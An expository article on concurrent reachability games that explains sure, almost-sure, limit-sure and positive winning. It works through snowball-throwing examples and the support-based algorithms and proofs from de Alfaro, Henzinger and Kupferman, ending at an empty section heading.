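# Almost-Sure and Positive Winning in Concurrent Reachability Games, and Why the Answers Do Not Depend on Exact Probabilities

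## What a concurrent reachability game is and what it can mean to win one

A concurrent reachability game is a two-player game played in rounds over a finite set of states. In each round, both players choose a move at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. The two moves together determine either the next state or a probability distribution from which it is drawn. Player 1 wants play to eventually reach one of a given set of target states, and Player 2 wants to prevent this.

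Computer scientists use such games to model a system that must achieve a goal in an environment it does not control. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) starts with the simpler case of a closed system, which takes no input from outside. Its behaviour is a graph, and it can get from state s to state t exactly when the graph contains a path from s to t. An open system takes input as it runs, so its environment partly determines each step. The paper therefore models an open system as a game between the system, which is player 1, and its environment. A winning strategy for player 1 is then a design for a controller.

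An engineer who cannot predict a system's environment wants a guarantee that holds whatever the environment does. Modeling the environment as an opponent who may do anything is a convenient way to express this requirement, even if the environment is not hostile. Simultaneous moves suit systems whose components emit signals in the same step, and distributed systems in which no component learns another's move before their joint effect appears.

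### The model

Four things specify a game:

- a finite set S of states;
- for each state and each player, a finite and non-empty set of moves available there;
- a transition function δ, which gives, for every state s, every move a of player 1 and every move b of player 2, a probability distribution δ(s, a, b) over the next state;
- a target set T, consisting of some of the states in S.

In each round, player 1 picks a move a and player 2 independently picks a move b. If the current state is s, the next state is t with probability δ(s, a, b)(t). Both players see the new state, and the next round begins there. Repeating this forever produces an infinite sequence of states, called a play. By convention, a play never leaves T after reaching it. This doesn't affect who wins, because player 1 has already won by then.

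The support of a transition is the set of next states that have positive probability, given the current state and both players' moves. A transition that leads to t with probability 0.999 and to u with probability 0.001 has the support {t, u}, and so does a fair coin toss between t and u. The algorithms for the qualitative questions below need only the supports of the transitions, not the exact probabilities. De Alfaro and colleagues also use supports to measure the size of a game, by adding up the number of states in each support over every state and every pair of moves.

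A strategy is a rule that gives, for every history of play, a probability for each available move. In de Alfaro and colleagues a history is the list of states visited so far. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen (2014), in *Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games*, put the past moves into it as well. For reachability in finite games this makes no difference to who wins, because both players can manage with strategies that ignore past moves. Several restricted kinds of strategy matter later:

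- A deterministic strategy always gives one move probability 1.
- A memoryless strategy looks only at the current state. Many papers call it stationary.
- A counting strategy looks only at the current state and the number of rounds played. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen call it a Markov strategy.
- A finite-memory strategy looks at the current state and a bounded number of bits about the past. A counting strategy is in general not of this kind, since the count grows without limit.

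The patience of a memoryless strategy measures how delicate it is, and equals one divided by the smallest positive probability the strategy gives to a move. A strategy that chooses between two moves by tossing a fair coin has patience 2, and one that plays its rarest move with probability one in a million has patience 1,000,000.

Some familiar models are special cases. In a turn-based game, such as chess, at most one player has a choice in each state, so the players never choose at the same time. In a Markov decision process, only one player ever has a choice, and chance determines the rest. If neither player ever has a choice, the game is a Markov chain, an ordinary random process. Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Games on Graphs*, count chance as half a player, which makes a Markov decision process a 1½-player game. Whether or not it is one of these special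 cases, a game is deterministic if every support contains a single state. Its transitions then involve no chance, but the players may still randomise their choices.

### Where the model comes from

Lloyd Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced games in which two players' simultaneous choices move play from state to state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe this as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's games stop with probability 1, which is mathematically equivalent to discounting later payoffs. A reachability game, however, can go on forever without reaching the target, even while the target remains reachable. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, credit the extension to infinite play to two 1957 papers, one by Gillette and one by Hugh Everett.

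Everett's version is the closer ancestor. Participants at a Princeton conference discussed Everett's *Recursive Games* (1955) two years before it appeared in print. Thuijsman explains in a survey, also called *Recursive Games*, that each round of a recursive game either ends the game with a payoff or sends the players to another round, possibly in a different state, without a payoff. A concurrent reachability game is a recursive game in which reaching the target pays 1 and every other outcome, including endless play, pays 0. The definition has to specify a payoff for endless play because the other payoffs come only when the game ends. Everett proved that finite games of this kind have a value, a best probability in the sense defined below, and that both players have memoryless strategies that come arbitrarily close to it.

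Finding a value, which is a number, is quantitative analysis. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman asked a coarser question, which was from which states player 1 can be certain, or as good as certain, of reaching the target. They found several ways of being as good as certain. They presented this work at a computer science conference in 1998 and published it with the proofs in a journal in 2007.

### Ways of winning

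Once each player has fixed a strategy, every event has a definite probability. We write σ for a strategy of player 1, τ for a strategy of player 2, and P(s, σ, τ) for the probability that play starting in s reaches T when the players use σ and τ. We also write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every".

| Way of winning from s | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | Player 1 has a strategy under which every possible play reaches the target | ∃σ ∀τ: every play from s that σ and τ make possible reaches T |
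| Almost-sure | Player 1 has one strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 against every strategy of player 2 | ∃σ ∀τ: P(s, σ, τ) = 1 |
| Limit-sure | For every margin above zero, player 1 has a strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 1 minus that margin | ∀ε > 0 ∃σ ∀τ: P(s, σ, τ) ≥ 1 − ε |
| Positive | Player 1 has one strategy that reaches the target with positive probability against every strategy of player 2 | ∃σ ∀τ: P(s, σ, τ) > 0 |

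Sure winning requires every play to reach the target, while almost-sure winning requires only that the target be reached with probability 1. Somebody who tosses a fair coin until it lands heads will get heads with probability 1, but an endless run of tails is still a possible play because no single toss in it is impossible. Almost-sure winning allows such plays as long as their total probability is zero.

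In every row, ∃σ comes before ∀τ, so player 1 commits to a strategy first, and player 2 may choose hers knowing his, including its exact probabilities. She also sees how play has gone so far, but she does not know how his random choice in the current round will come out. A single round of matching pennies shows why these conditions matter. Each player shows one side of a coin, and player 1 reaches the target if the sides match. If he commits to heads, she shows tails and he cannot win. If he commits to tossing the coin, he matches her with probability 1/2, even though she knows his plan. If instead she had to commit first and could not randomise, he would copy her and win every time.

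So with deterministic strategies the order of commitment can decide a game. With randomised strategies, somewhat surprisingly, it cannot. Asadi and Chatterjee state the classical theorem, which goes back to Everett for reachability: player 1 can secure the same probability, or come equally close to it, whichever player commits first. This common number is the value of the state,

v(s) = sup over σ of inf over τ of P(s, σ, τ).

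Here inf (infimum) takes the worst case for player 1 over player 2's strategies against a given σ, and sup (supremum) takes the best case over player 1's choices of σ. The value is therefore the highest probability of reaching the target that player 1 can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) gives a three-state game with value 1/2 in which player 1 can guarantee any probability below 1/2 but not 1/2 itself. Player 2, by contrast, always has a memoryless strategy that keeps the probability of reaching the target at most v(s).

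In the definition of limit-sure winning, the margin ε comes before the strategy σ, so player 1 may use one strategy to win with probability at least 99 per cent and a different one for 99.9 per cent. If a single σ had to work for every ε > 0, its probability of winning would have to be at least 1 − ε for every ε, and therefore 1, so the definition would be the same as that of almost-sure winning.

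Each way of winning implies the next weaker one, and the proofs are short. If every possible play reaches the target, the probability of reaching it is 1, so a strategy that wins surely also wins almost surely. A strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 is good enough for every margin, so almost-sure winning implies limit-sure winning. And from a limit-sure state player 1 can take the margin 1/2 and get a strategy that reaches the target with probability at least 1/2, which is positive. In terms of sets of states,

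Sure ⊆ Almost-sure ⊆ Limit-sure ⊆ Positive.

Each of these inclusions can be strict. De Alfaro and colleagues show this for the first two with two small games about snowballs, left-or-right and hide-or-run, which later sections return to. The round of matching pennies shows it for the third, since player 1 can guarantee winning with probability 1/2 but no higher.

The value determines whether player 1 can win in two of the four ways. Limit-sure winning is equivalent to v(s) = 1, directly from the definitions. Positive winning is equivalent to v(s) > 0, but this needs a further argument. The definition requires only a positive probability against each reply, and player 2 might be able to make that probability arbitrarily small by varying the reply. The equivalence holds because, if the value is zero, player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to exactly zero, so no σ can win positively. A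 state with value 1 may be sure winning, almost-sure winning or only limit-sure winning, so the value alone does not determine whether player 1 can win surely or almost surely.

Qualitative analysis means finding the sets in the chain above without computing values. De Alfaro and colleagues apply the term to sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning, while *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) applies it to sure, almost-sure and positive winning. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen give the practical example of analysing a randomised scheduler to check that every thread makes progress with probability 1. A lower probability might be acceptable, but it is hard to say which, given how much a model simplifies the real system.

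Player 2's counterpart to a winning strategy is a spoiling strategy, which defeats a given way of winning from every state where player 1 cannot win in that way. To spoil almost-sure winning, she needs one τ that keeps P(s, σ, τ) below 1 for every σ and every state s outside the almost-sure set. To spoil limit-sure winning, she must keep the probability below 1 by a fixed amount that does not depend on σ. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that spoiling strategies always exist for sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning, and Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen report the same for positive winning, so for each way of winning, every state is one where either player 1 can win or player 2 can stop him.

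De Alfaro and colleagues show that in a game that is both turn-based and deterministic, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide and the value of every state is 0 or 1. Positive winning therefore coincides with them too, so player 1 either wins in every sense or in none. In a turn-based game with random transitions, sure and almost-sure winning can differ, as they do for the coin tosser, but almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide and can differ only when the players move simultaneously.

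### A game with four states

The following game illustrates most of these distinctions and is small enough to work through by hand. It has a target h, a throwing state p, a gamble state g and a trap d, so T = {h}. Once play reaches h or d, it stays in that state.

In p, player 2 stands at the left or right window, and player 1 throws a snowball left, throws it right, or jumps. A throw at her side hits her and leads to h. Any other throw misses, and play stays in p. A jump leads to g if she stands left and to h if she stands right. In g, only player 1 has a choice. Player 1 either waits, which keeps play in g, or gambles, which leads to h with probability q = 1/2 and to d otherwise.

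| State | Player 1 | Player 2 | Next state | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | throw left | stand left | h | {h} |
| p | throw left | stand right | p | {p} |
| p | throw right | stand left | p | {p} |
| p | throw right | stand right | h | {h} |
| p | jump | stand left | g | {g} |
| p | jump | stand right | h | {h} |
| g | wait | (no choice) | g | {g} |
| g | gamble | (no choice) | h with probability q, d with probability 1 − q | {h, d} |
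| h | (no choice) | (no choice) | h | {h} |
| d | (no choice) | (no choice) | d | {d} |

The supports contain eleven entries in total, so the game has size 11. It is not turn-based, because both players have a choice in p. But once play enters g, player 2 never chooses again, and the rest of the game is a Markov decision process for player 1.

A memoryless strategy for player 1 assigns probabilities to three moves in p and two in g. In p, he might throw left or right with probability 0.45 each and jump with probability 0.1, and in g he might always gamble. The patience of this strategy is 10. A counting strategy could instead jump with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, dividing the remaining probability equally between the two throws.

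A pair of strategies determines the probability of reaching the target from each starting state. If player 1 always throws left and player 2 always stands right, play stays in p forever, so P(p, σ, τ) = 0. If player 1 instead jumps in the first round and gambles in g, the probability is 1/2 if player 2 stands left in that round and 1 if player 2 stands right.

The gamble is the only random transition in the game; all other randomness comes from the players. The table uses the letter q instead of a number because the last column is the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the support of the gamble is {h, d} whether q is 0.9 or 0.001. The support changes only if q = 1, which removes d, or q = 0, which removes h.

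## Positive winning, shown by a single throw

A one-round game is enough to illustrate positive winning, the weakest of the four ways of winning. Player 1 throws a single snowball at the left or the right window, and player 2 stands behind one of them. If he picks her window, play moves to the target state, hit. Otherwise it moves to a trap, missed. De Alfaro and colleagues get this game by stopping their left-or-right game after its first round. Apart from the story, it is the same as the round of matching pennies described earlier.

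There is only one round, so the probability x that player 1 throws left describes his whole strategy. He hits player 2 with probability x if she stands left and 1 − x if she stands right. She knows x, so she stands behind the window he is less likely to choose, and the hit probability he can guarantee is the smaller of x and 1 − x. This is largest at x = 1/2, when he hits her with probability 1/2 wherever she stands. The value of the starting state is therefore 1/2, and the state is neither almost-sure nor limit-sure winning.

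The state is positively winning, and player 1 does not need a fair coin to win positively. With x = 0.001 he guarantees only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, but that is still positive. Only x = 0 and x = 1 fail, because each leaves one window safe. So positive winning depends only on which moves he plays with positive probability. De Alfaro and colleagues use the same game to show that a deterministic game can have a value other than 0 or 1 when the players move simultaneously.

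### Computing the positive winning set

In a game with more rounds, we can find the positively winning states by working backwards from the target. Let W₀ be the target set T. Given Wₖ, form Wₖ₊₁ by adding every state s that meets the following condition:

for every move b of player 2, there is a move a of player 1 such that the support of δ(s, a, b) contains a state in Wₖ.

The procedure stops when a round adds no states, and W is the final set. If the game has n states and at least one of them is a target, at most n − 1 rounds can add a state.

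The condition lets a depend on b, even though player 1 has to move without seeing b. This works because he can play every move with positive probability, so whatever she chooses, he has a positive chance of playing the right answer. In the one-throw game, throwing left answers standing left and throwing right answers standing right, so the first round adds the starting state. The rule that de Alfaro and colleagues give for sure winning is much stricter. It adds s only if there is a single move a for which, whatever b is, every possible next state is in the set found so far. The starting state of the one-throw game does not meet this condition.

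The states outside W are the states of value 0, and Bertrand and colleagues call the method for finding them folklore. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) calls W the positive attractor in turn-based games.

Applied literally, the rule goes through the whole game again in every round, which can take quadratic time. Counters avoid the repetition:

1. For each state s outside T, set a counter c(s) to the number of moves player 2 has in s. The counter records how many of her moves player 1 cannot yet answer.
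2. For each state t, list all the combinations (s, a, b) whose support contains t.
3. Put the target states in a queue.
4. Take a state t from the queue and go through its list. For each (s, a, b) with s outside the set found so far, check whether b already has a mark at s. If it has none, mark it and reduce c(s) by one. If c(s) is now 0, add s to the set and to the queue.
5. Repeat step 4 until the queue is empty.

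Each state enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm handles each entry of each support at most once. Therefore, the running time is linear in the size of the game as defined earlier. Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen contrast this with the quadratic time of the best known algorithm for almost-sure winning.

In the four-state game with the throwing state p, the gamble state g, the target h and the trap d, the counters start at 2 for p, 1 for g and 1 for d. The queue contains only h. Working through the list for h has these effects:

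| Combination leading to h | Effect |
|---|---|
| p, throw left, stand left | marks stand left; c(p) falls to 1 |
| p, throw right, stand right | marks stand right; c(p) falls to 0, so p joins |
| p, jump, stand right | none, because p has already joined |
| g, gamble | marks player 2's only move; c(g) falls to 0, so g joins |

The states p and g then go through the queue without adding any states. The only move at d leads back to d, so c(d) stays at 1 and d is never added. The answer is W = {h, p, g}. The algorithm has handled every support entry except the two that lead to d, one from the gamble and one from d itself. It has used q, the probability that the gamble succeeds, only to note that h is in the support.

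### Why the algorithm is correct

The proof must show both that player 1 can win positively from every state in W and that player 2 can prevent this when play starts in any other state.

For the first half, let η be the smallest positive transition probability in the game and m the largest number of moves that either player has in any state. In every state, Player 1 plays all his available moves with equal probability, so each move has probability at least 1/m.

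Take a state s that joined in round k, and suppose player 2 chooses the move b. By the condition for joining, player 1 has some move a that leads into Wₖ₋₁ with probability at least η. He plays a with probability at least 1/m, independently of her choice, so play enters Wₖ₋₁ with probability at least η/m. This holds for each of her moves, and so also for any random mixture of them, whatever has happened earlier in the play. After one such step, play is in a state that joined in an earlier round, or in the target itself, and the argument applies again. At most n − 1 successful steps lead to the target. The probability of reaching it is therefore at least (η/m)ⁿ⁻¹, and so at least

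(η/m)ⁿ.

De Alfaro and colleagues prove a more general lemma by the same induction, but they state it with an unspecified positive number in place of (η/m)ⁿ.

The bound is usually far below the true probability. In the four-state game with q = 1/2, η = 1/2, m = 3 and n = 4, so the bound is (1/6)⁴ = 1/1296. Player 2's best reply to uniform play from p is always to stand left. Then a third of the time player 1 hits her at once, a third of the time he misses and they repeat the round, and a third of the time he jumps to g, from which he reaches h with probability 1/2. If y is his overall chance of reaching h, then y = 1/3 + y/3 + 1/6, so y = 3/4. He can do better by tossing a coin between the two throws in every round, which reaches h with probability 1. But he can use uniform play without computing W, and needs the algorithm only to find out whether it will work.

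Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen report that patience m is sufficient for positive winning and, in some games, necessary. Uniform play shows that it is sufficient. It is necessary in the one-throw game with m windows, where player 1 must throw at every window with positive probability because player 2 could stand behind any window he left out. These m probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/m.

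For the second half of the proof, let C be the set of states outside W. The algorithm never added these states to W, so in each of them player 2 has a move that leads only to states in C, whatever player 1 plays. She fixes one such move for each state in C and always plays it. Play that starts in C then stays there forever, and since C contains no target state, no possible play reaches the target. This is stronger than reaching the target with probability zero. The strategy is deterministic and memoryless, and it works even if player 1 knows it in advance.

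So C is the largest set of non-target states in which player 2 can confine play. To see that it is the largest, take any set D of non-target states in which she can confine play. No state of D is in W₀. If no state of D is in Wₖ, then in each state of D she has a move that keeps play inside D and therefore out of Wₖ, so the next round adds no state of D. Hence no state of D is in W, and D is contained in C. De Alfaro and colleagues compute C directly, by starting with all the non-target states and repeatedly removing those where player 2 has no single move that is sure to keep play inside the remaining set. Each round removes exactly the states that the algorithm above adds in that round. The algorithm for almost-sure winning computes confinement sets repeatedly.

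The backward computation always stops in a finite game because there are only finitely many states, but it can also stop in an infinite one. Stan, Najib and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games*, study systems whose components communicate over a channel that can hold any number of messages, so there are infinitely many states. In each round, each message disappears with a fixed probability. If a player can enter some set with positive probability in one round, he can still do so with extra messages in the channel, because they may all disappear, provided the last message is the same so that the same moves are available. Stan and colleagues prove that sets with this property cannot keep growing forever, so the computation stops after finitely many rounds. The answer does not depend on the exact probability of losing a message. In one of their examples, an attacker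 jams a transmission by choosing the same letter as the sender at the same moment, and he chooses between the two letters at random, much as player 1 does with his snowball.

### Positive winning and the value

The two halves of the proof also show, without assuming that player 2 has an optimal strategy, that positive winning is equivalent to having a value above zero. From a state in W, uniform play guarantees a winning probability of at least (η/m)ⁿ against every reply, so the value is at least that large. Every state in C has value zero, so no state has a value strictly between 0 and (η/m)ⁿ. Almost-sure winning, however, is not equivalent to having value 1.

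Numerical algorithms use the equivalence at value zero. Grobelna and colleagues approximate values by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each state and improving both until they are close. Their algorithm first finds the states of value zero and sets the upper bound to 0 there and to 1 everywhere else, and only then starts improving the bounds. Without this first step, the upper bound for d in the four-state game would start at 1 and stay there, since each update computes d's new bound from its old one.

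A value above zero may still be extremely small. The gamble state g has value q, so if q is one in a million, its value is too. In longer games, such factors multiply. Suppose player 1 has to make ten successful throws in a row, each at one of ten windows, and player 2 chooses a window afresh each time. A throw at the right window succeeds with probability only 1/10, and any failure ends the game in a trap. If player 1 chooses his windows uniformly, each throw succeeds with probability 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, whichever window player 2 chooses. Player 2 can hold him to 1/100 by choosing uniformly too. The value at the start is therefore (1/100)¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. The game has twelve states, ten for the throws and one each for the target and the trap, so the general bound gives (1/100)¹² = 10⁻²⁴, which is not far below the true value.

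The algorithm adds the state before the last throw in its first round, the state before that in its second, and the starting state in its tenth. It therefore classes the starting state as positively winning, just as it does the starting state of the one-throw game, whose value is 1/2. If the players completed one ten-throw game every second, player 1 would wait about three trillion years on average for his first win.

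## Almost-sure winning, shown by repeated throws

In the one-throw game, a miss sends play to a trap. The left-or-right game of de Alfaro and colleagues is the same except that a miss leads to another round, and play continues until player 1 hits player 2. The game has two states, throw and hit, and none of its transitions is random. *Concurrent Omega-Regular Games* (de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2000) uses bits instead of windows, and player 1 wins as soon as both players choose the same bit.

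Suppose first that player 1 uses a deterministic strategy. As long as he misses, the history is the state throw repeated, so his strategy is a fixed infinite list of windows, such as left, left, right, left. Player 2 knows the list and stands behind the other window every time, so he never hits her. A more complicated list doesn't help him, even one from a pseudorandom number generator, if she knows the seed, because the seed determines the whole list.

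Now suppose he tosses a fair coin before each throw. He hits her with probability 1/2 in every round, wherever she stands and whatever has happened before. The probability that he is still missing after k rounds is 2⁻ᵏ, which tends to 0, so he hits her eventually with probability 1. The average number of rounds is

1 · 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 + 3 · 1/8 + … = 2.

The state throw is therefore almost-sure winning. It is not sure winning, because whatever strategy he uses, she has a reply that makes an endless run of misses possible. He is not certain to hit her within any fixed number of rounds, even though the average wait is only two rounds.

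De Alfaro and colleagues also describe the coin tosses as a single random choice, since tossing a coin every round has the same effect as drawing one infinite list of windows before the first round. Every list has a reply that dodges it forever, but she has to choose her reply without knowing which list he drew. Each reply dodges only one list, and the probability that he drew that list is zero.

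The coin need not be fair. If he throws left with probability x, where 0 < x < 1, her best choice is to stand behind the window he is less likely to choose, and he waits 1/min(x, 1 − x) rounds on average. With x = 0.001, that is a thousand rounds. The same x gave him only a one-in-a-thousand chance in the one-throw game, but here he can throw again after each miss.

Player 1 has to randomise in a game like this. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that if no transition is random and player 1 has a memoryless deterministic strategy that wins almost surely from every state where that is possible, the same strategy wins surely from those states. Once he fixes such a strategy, player 2 only chooses a path through a graph. If some path from one of those states avoided the target forever, she could take it, and the strategy would not win almost surely. Every path therefore reaches the target, within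 as many steps as there are states.

### Finding the almost-sure winning states

To win almost surely, player 1 needs a chance of reaching the target that he can take repeatedly without risk. A positive chance alone is not enough, because a failed attempt may prevent later ones from succeeding. In the gamble state g of the four-state game, for example, player 1 has a positive chance of reaching h, but if the gamble fails he ends up in the trap d.

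To find the states where player 1 can win almost surely, de Alfaro and colleagues repeatedly discard states and delete some of player 1's moves. Let U be the set of states still under consideration. At first, U contains every state and player 1 has all his moves. Player 2 keeps all her moves throughout.

1. Find C, the largest set of non-target states in U in which player 2 can confine play when player 1 uses only his remaining moves.
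2. Discard C from U. Then discard every state in which player 1 has no remaining move that is sure to keep play among the states left, and repeat this until it discards nothing more.
3. In each state left, delete every move of player 1 that could lead out of U against some move of player 2.
4. If this pass discarded any state, start again from step 1. Otherwise U is the answer.

Step 1 is the confinement computation from the previous section, except that player 1 may have fewer moves. In the first pass he has all his moves, so C is the set of states with value 0.

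One pass is not enough, because deleting moves can create new confinement sets. The fewer moves player 1 has, the easier it is for player 2 to find a move that keeps play in a set whatever player 1 does. A state can be kept in the first pass because it offers a way to the target, then removed in a later pass because a move needed to get there was deleted as too dangerous.

This happens twice in the four-state game. In the throwing state p, player 1 throws or jumps, and a jump leads to g if player 2 stands left. In g, he waits or gambles, and a gamble may lead to d.

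| Pass | Confinement set C | States left in U | Moves deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {d} | h, p, g | gamble, in g |
| 2 | {g} | h, p | jump, in p |
| 3 | empty | h, p | none |

In the first pass, player 2 can confine play only to d. The state g survives step 2 because player 1 can avoid d by waiting. Step 3 then deletes the gamble because it risks d, which leaves waiting as player 1's only move in g. In the second pass g is therefore a confinement set, although player 2 has no choice to make there. Player 1 could avoid d or try for the target, but not both. Once g is removed, the jump is dangerous too, so only the left-or-right game remains in p. In the third pass neither window is safe for player 2, so the answer is {h, p}.

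The positive winning set was {h, p, g}, so the two sets differ only in g, whose value is 1/2. The two analyses also treat the jump differently. For positive winning, player 1 could play all his moves, and doing so reached h with probability at least 3/4. For almost-sure winning, any regular use of the jump costs him something. If he jumps with probability j in every round and divides the rest equally between the throws, player 2's best reply is to stand left every time. His probability y of reaching h then satisfies

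y = (1 − j)/2 + y(1 − j)/2 + j/2,

which gives y = 1/(1 + j). With j = 0.1 he wins with probability 10/11, and only j = 0 gives him 1.

A longer chain of gambles shows how many passes the algorithm may need. Let g₁ be the gamble state above, with a fair coin. For each i from 2 to k, let a successful gamble in gᵢ lead to h and a failed one to gᵢ₋₁, with the option of waiting in every state. The first pass discards d, the second g₁, the third g₂, and each later pass one more state. The value of gₖ is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so player 1 can win from g₁₀ with probability above 0.999. The algorithm still discards g₁₀, because ten failures in a row are possible and lead to d.

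Each pass except the last discards at least one state, and none discards a target state, so a game with n states needs at most n passes. With the counters described earlier, each pass takes time linear in the size of the game, so the total time is at most proportional to n times the size, which de Alfaro and colleagues summarise as quadratic. On the chain of gambles, a program that starts each pass from scratch does take quadratic time, because the size of that game grows in proportion to n.

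### Why the answer is right, and how long player 1 waits

When the algorithm stops, player 1 has a memoryless winning strategy. In each state of U, he chooses among his remaining moves with equal probability. In p, he chooses each of the two throws with probability 1/2.

To see that it wins, note first that play never leaves U, because step 3 has deleted every move that could take it out. Second, player 2 cannot confine play to the non-target states of U, because the last pass found no confinement set. With only the remaining moves available to player 1, every state of U is therefore positively winning, and the lower bound from the previous section applies. Let u be the number of states in U, m the largest number of moves that player 1 still has in any of them, and η the smallest positive probability in the transitions those moves allow. From any state of U, he reaches the target within u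 − 1 rounds with probability at least

r = (η/m)ᵘ⁻¹.

If he fails, play is still in U and he has the same chance in the next u − 1 rounds. The probability of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − r)ᵏ, which tends to 0, so he reaches the target with probability 1. The average number of attempts is at most 1/r, so the average number of rounds is at most (u − 1)/r. In the four-state game only p and h remain, so u = 2, m = 2 and η = 1. The bound is then two rounds, which equals the average wait in the left-or-right game.

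In longer games the wait can be enormous. Suppose player 1 has to hit player 2 k times in a row, and a miss sends him back to the start. If player 2 chooses her window by tossing a fair coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2 whatever player 1 does. He then needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 rounds on average, the same as the expected number of fair coin tosses needed to get k heads in a row. For k = 30 this is more than two billion rounds, even though the game has only 31 states and player 1 wins it almost surely. So although de Alfaro and colleagues prove that the expected time is bounded for every almost-sure winning state, it may still be too long for practical use. The bound also depends on the transition probabilities, through η, although the set U does not.

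Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen report that a patience of m, where m is the number of moves, is enough for both almost-sure and positive winning. In turn-based games, player 1 doesn't need to randomise. De Alfaro and colleagues construct a deterministic strategy for these games by choosing, in each state, one of the moves that broke player 2's confinement of that state when the last pass computed C.

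We still need to show that the algorithm never discards a state from which player 1 can win almost surely. We use induction on the passes, assuming that player 1 cannot win almost surely from any state discarded in an earlier pass. Let C be the confinement set of the current pass. Suppose play starts in C and player 1 uses some strategy σ, which player 2 knows. Player 2 starts by confining play to C, and there are two cases.

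- If σ never gives a deleted move positive probability while she does this, she carries on forever and he never reaches the target.
- Otherwise, play has a positive probability of reaching a history after which σ gives positive probability to some deleted move a. The algorithm deleted a because some move b of hers, played against a, may lead to a state discarded earlier. She plays b at that point. With positive probability, play then enters a state from which she can hold his chance of winning below 1.

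In both cases his overall probability of winning is below 1.

Step 2 also discards the states outside C from which player 1 cannot be sure of avoiding C. From such a state, player 2 can play all her moves with equal probability. Play then has a positive probability of reaching C or a state discarded earlier, by the argument for positive winning with the players' roles exchanged. She then continues as above.

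In this proof, player 2 chooses her reply after seeing player 1's strategy σ, which is all that the definition of almost-sure winning requires. A single spoiling strategy that works against every σ must be constructed more carefully, because player 2 does not know in which round player 1 will take a risk.

The proof also leads to a description of the almost-sure winning set that doesn't mention passes. De Alfaro and colleagues show that this set is the largest set U of states with two properties: player 1 can keep play in U forever, and player 2 cannot confine play to the non-target part of U when he uses only moves that are sure to stay in U. They proved directly that player 1 wins almost surely from any set with these properties, but they needed the analysis of the algorithm to prove the converse, that the almost-sure winning set is no larger than the largest such set.

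### The same problem as a turn-based game

The algorithm has a loop inside a loop. The inner loop computes a confinement set, and the outer one repeats this for a shrinking U. Logicians write such computations as nested fixed points. Writing supp(s, a, b) for the support of δ(s, a, b), the almost-sure winning set is

νX. μY. T ∪ { s : for every b there is an a such that supp(s, a, b) meets Y, and supp(s, a, b′) ⊆ X for every b′ }.

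The symbol μ (least fixed point) means that Y starts empty and grows until it stops changing. The symbol ν (greatest fixed point) means that X starts as the set of all states and repeatedly shrinks to the result of the inner computation until it stops changing. The last condition allows player 1 to use only safe moves, which are those that keep play in X against every reply. Without this condition, the inner part is the rule for positive winning.

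In the four-state game, X starts as {h, p, g, d}. Every move is then safe, so the inner computation gives the positive winning set {h, p, g}. When X is {h, p, g}, the gamble is no longer safe, and the inner computation gives {h, p}. The next round gives {h, p} again.

The same nesting appears in Büchi games that involve no chance, where player 1 tries to visit a given set B of states infinitely often instead of reaching a target once. *Trading Probability for Fairness* (Jurdziński, Kupferman and Henzinger, 2002) shows that finding the almost-sure winning states of a concurrent reachability game amounts to solving a turn-based Büchi game with no random transitions.

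The obvious translation, in which one player moves first and the other second, gives the wrong answer. If player 2 had to show her window before player 1 threw, he would hit her in the first round. If he had to announce his throw, she would dodge forever. Jurdziński and colleagues replace each simultaneous choice in a non-target state s by a short exchange instead:

1. Player 2 names a move b.
2. Player 1 answers with a move a.
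3. Player 2 accepts or challenges. If she accepts, player 1 picks the next state from the support of δ(s, a, b). If she challenges, she names another move b′ and picks the next state herself from the support of δ(s, a, b′), and play passes through a state of B on the way.

The target states also belong to B, so player 1 wins if play reaches one of them. He wins this game surely from exactly the states where he wins the original game almost surely.

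In this exchange, player 2 can test either of the two conditions in the formula. If she accepts, she tests whether a gives player 1 a chance of progress against b, and he picks the next state, as if he were lucky. If she challenges, she tests whether a is safe, and she picks the next state, as if he were as unlucky as possible. He gets a visit to B each time she challenges, so she cannot win merely by challenging forever. She has to use a challenge to move play to a state where he can no longer win.

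In p, suppose she names standing left and he answers by throwing left. If she accepts, play goes to h. If she challenges by standing right, the snowball misses and play returns to p after a visit to B. Endless challenges correspond to endless misses, which have probability zero when he tosses a coin, so it is right to count them as a win for him. In g, if he answers by waiting, she accepts every time and play stays in g without another visit to B. If he gambles, she challenges and picks d. He loses either way, which matches the algorithm's result.

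The translation in the other direction is easier. It adds a new target state to a turn-based Büchi game, and each visit to B leads there with probability 1/2. If player 1 can visit B infinitely often, he reaches the target with probability 1. If player 2 can limit him to finitely many visits, there is a positive probability that none of them leads to the target.

Both translations take linear time, so a faster algorithm for either problem would give one for the other. They also show that requiring probability 1 removes a difference in difficulty between reaching a target once and reaching it infinitely often. Both take quadratic time for almost-sure winning in concurrent games, whereas for sure winning, reaching the target once takes linear time and the best known algorithms for reaching it infinitely often take quadratic time. Stan and colleagues use the almost-sure algorithm for both goals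 in their games with lossy channels. It finds the states from which a player can visit a target set infinitely often with probability 1, and the winning strategy is again to choose uniformly among the moves that are sure to stay within these states.

### Whether quadratic time is necessary

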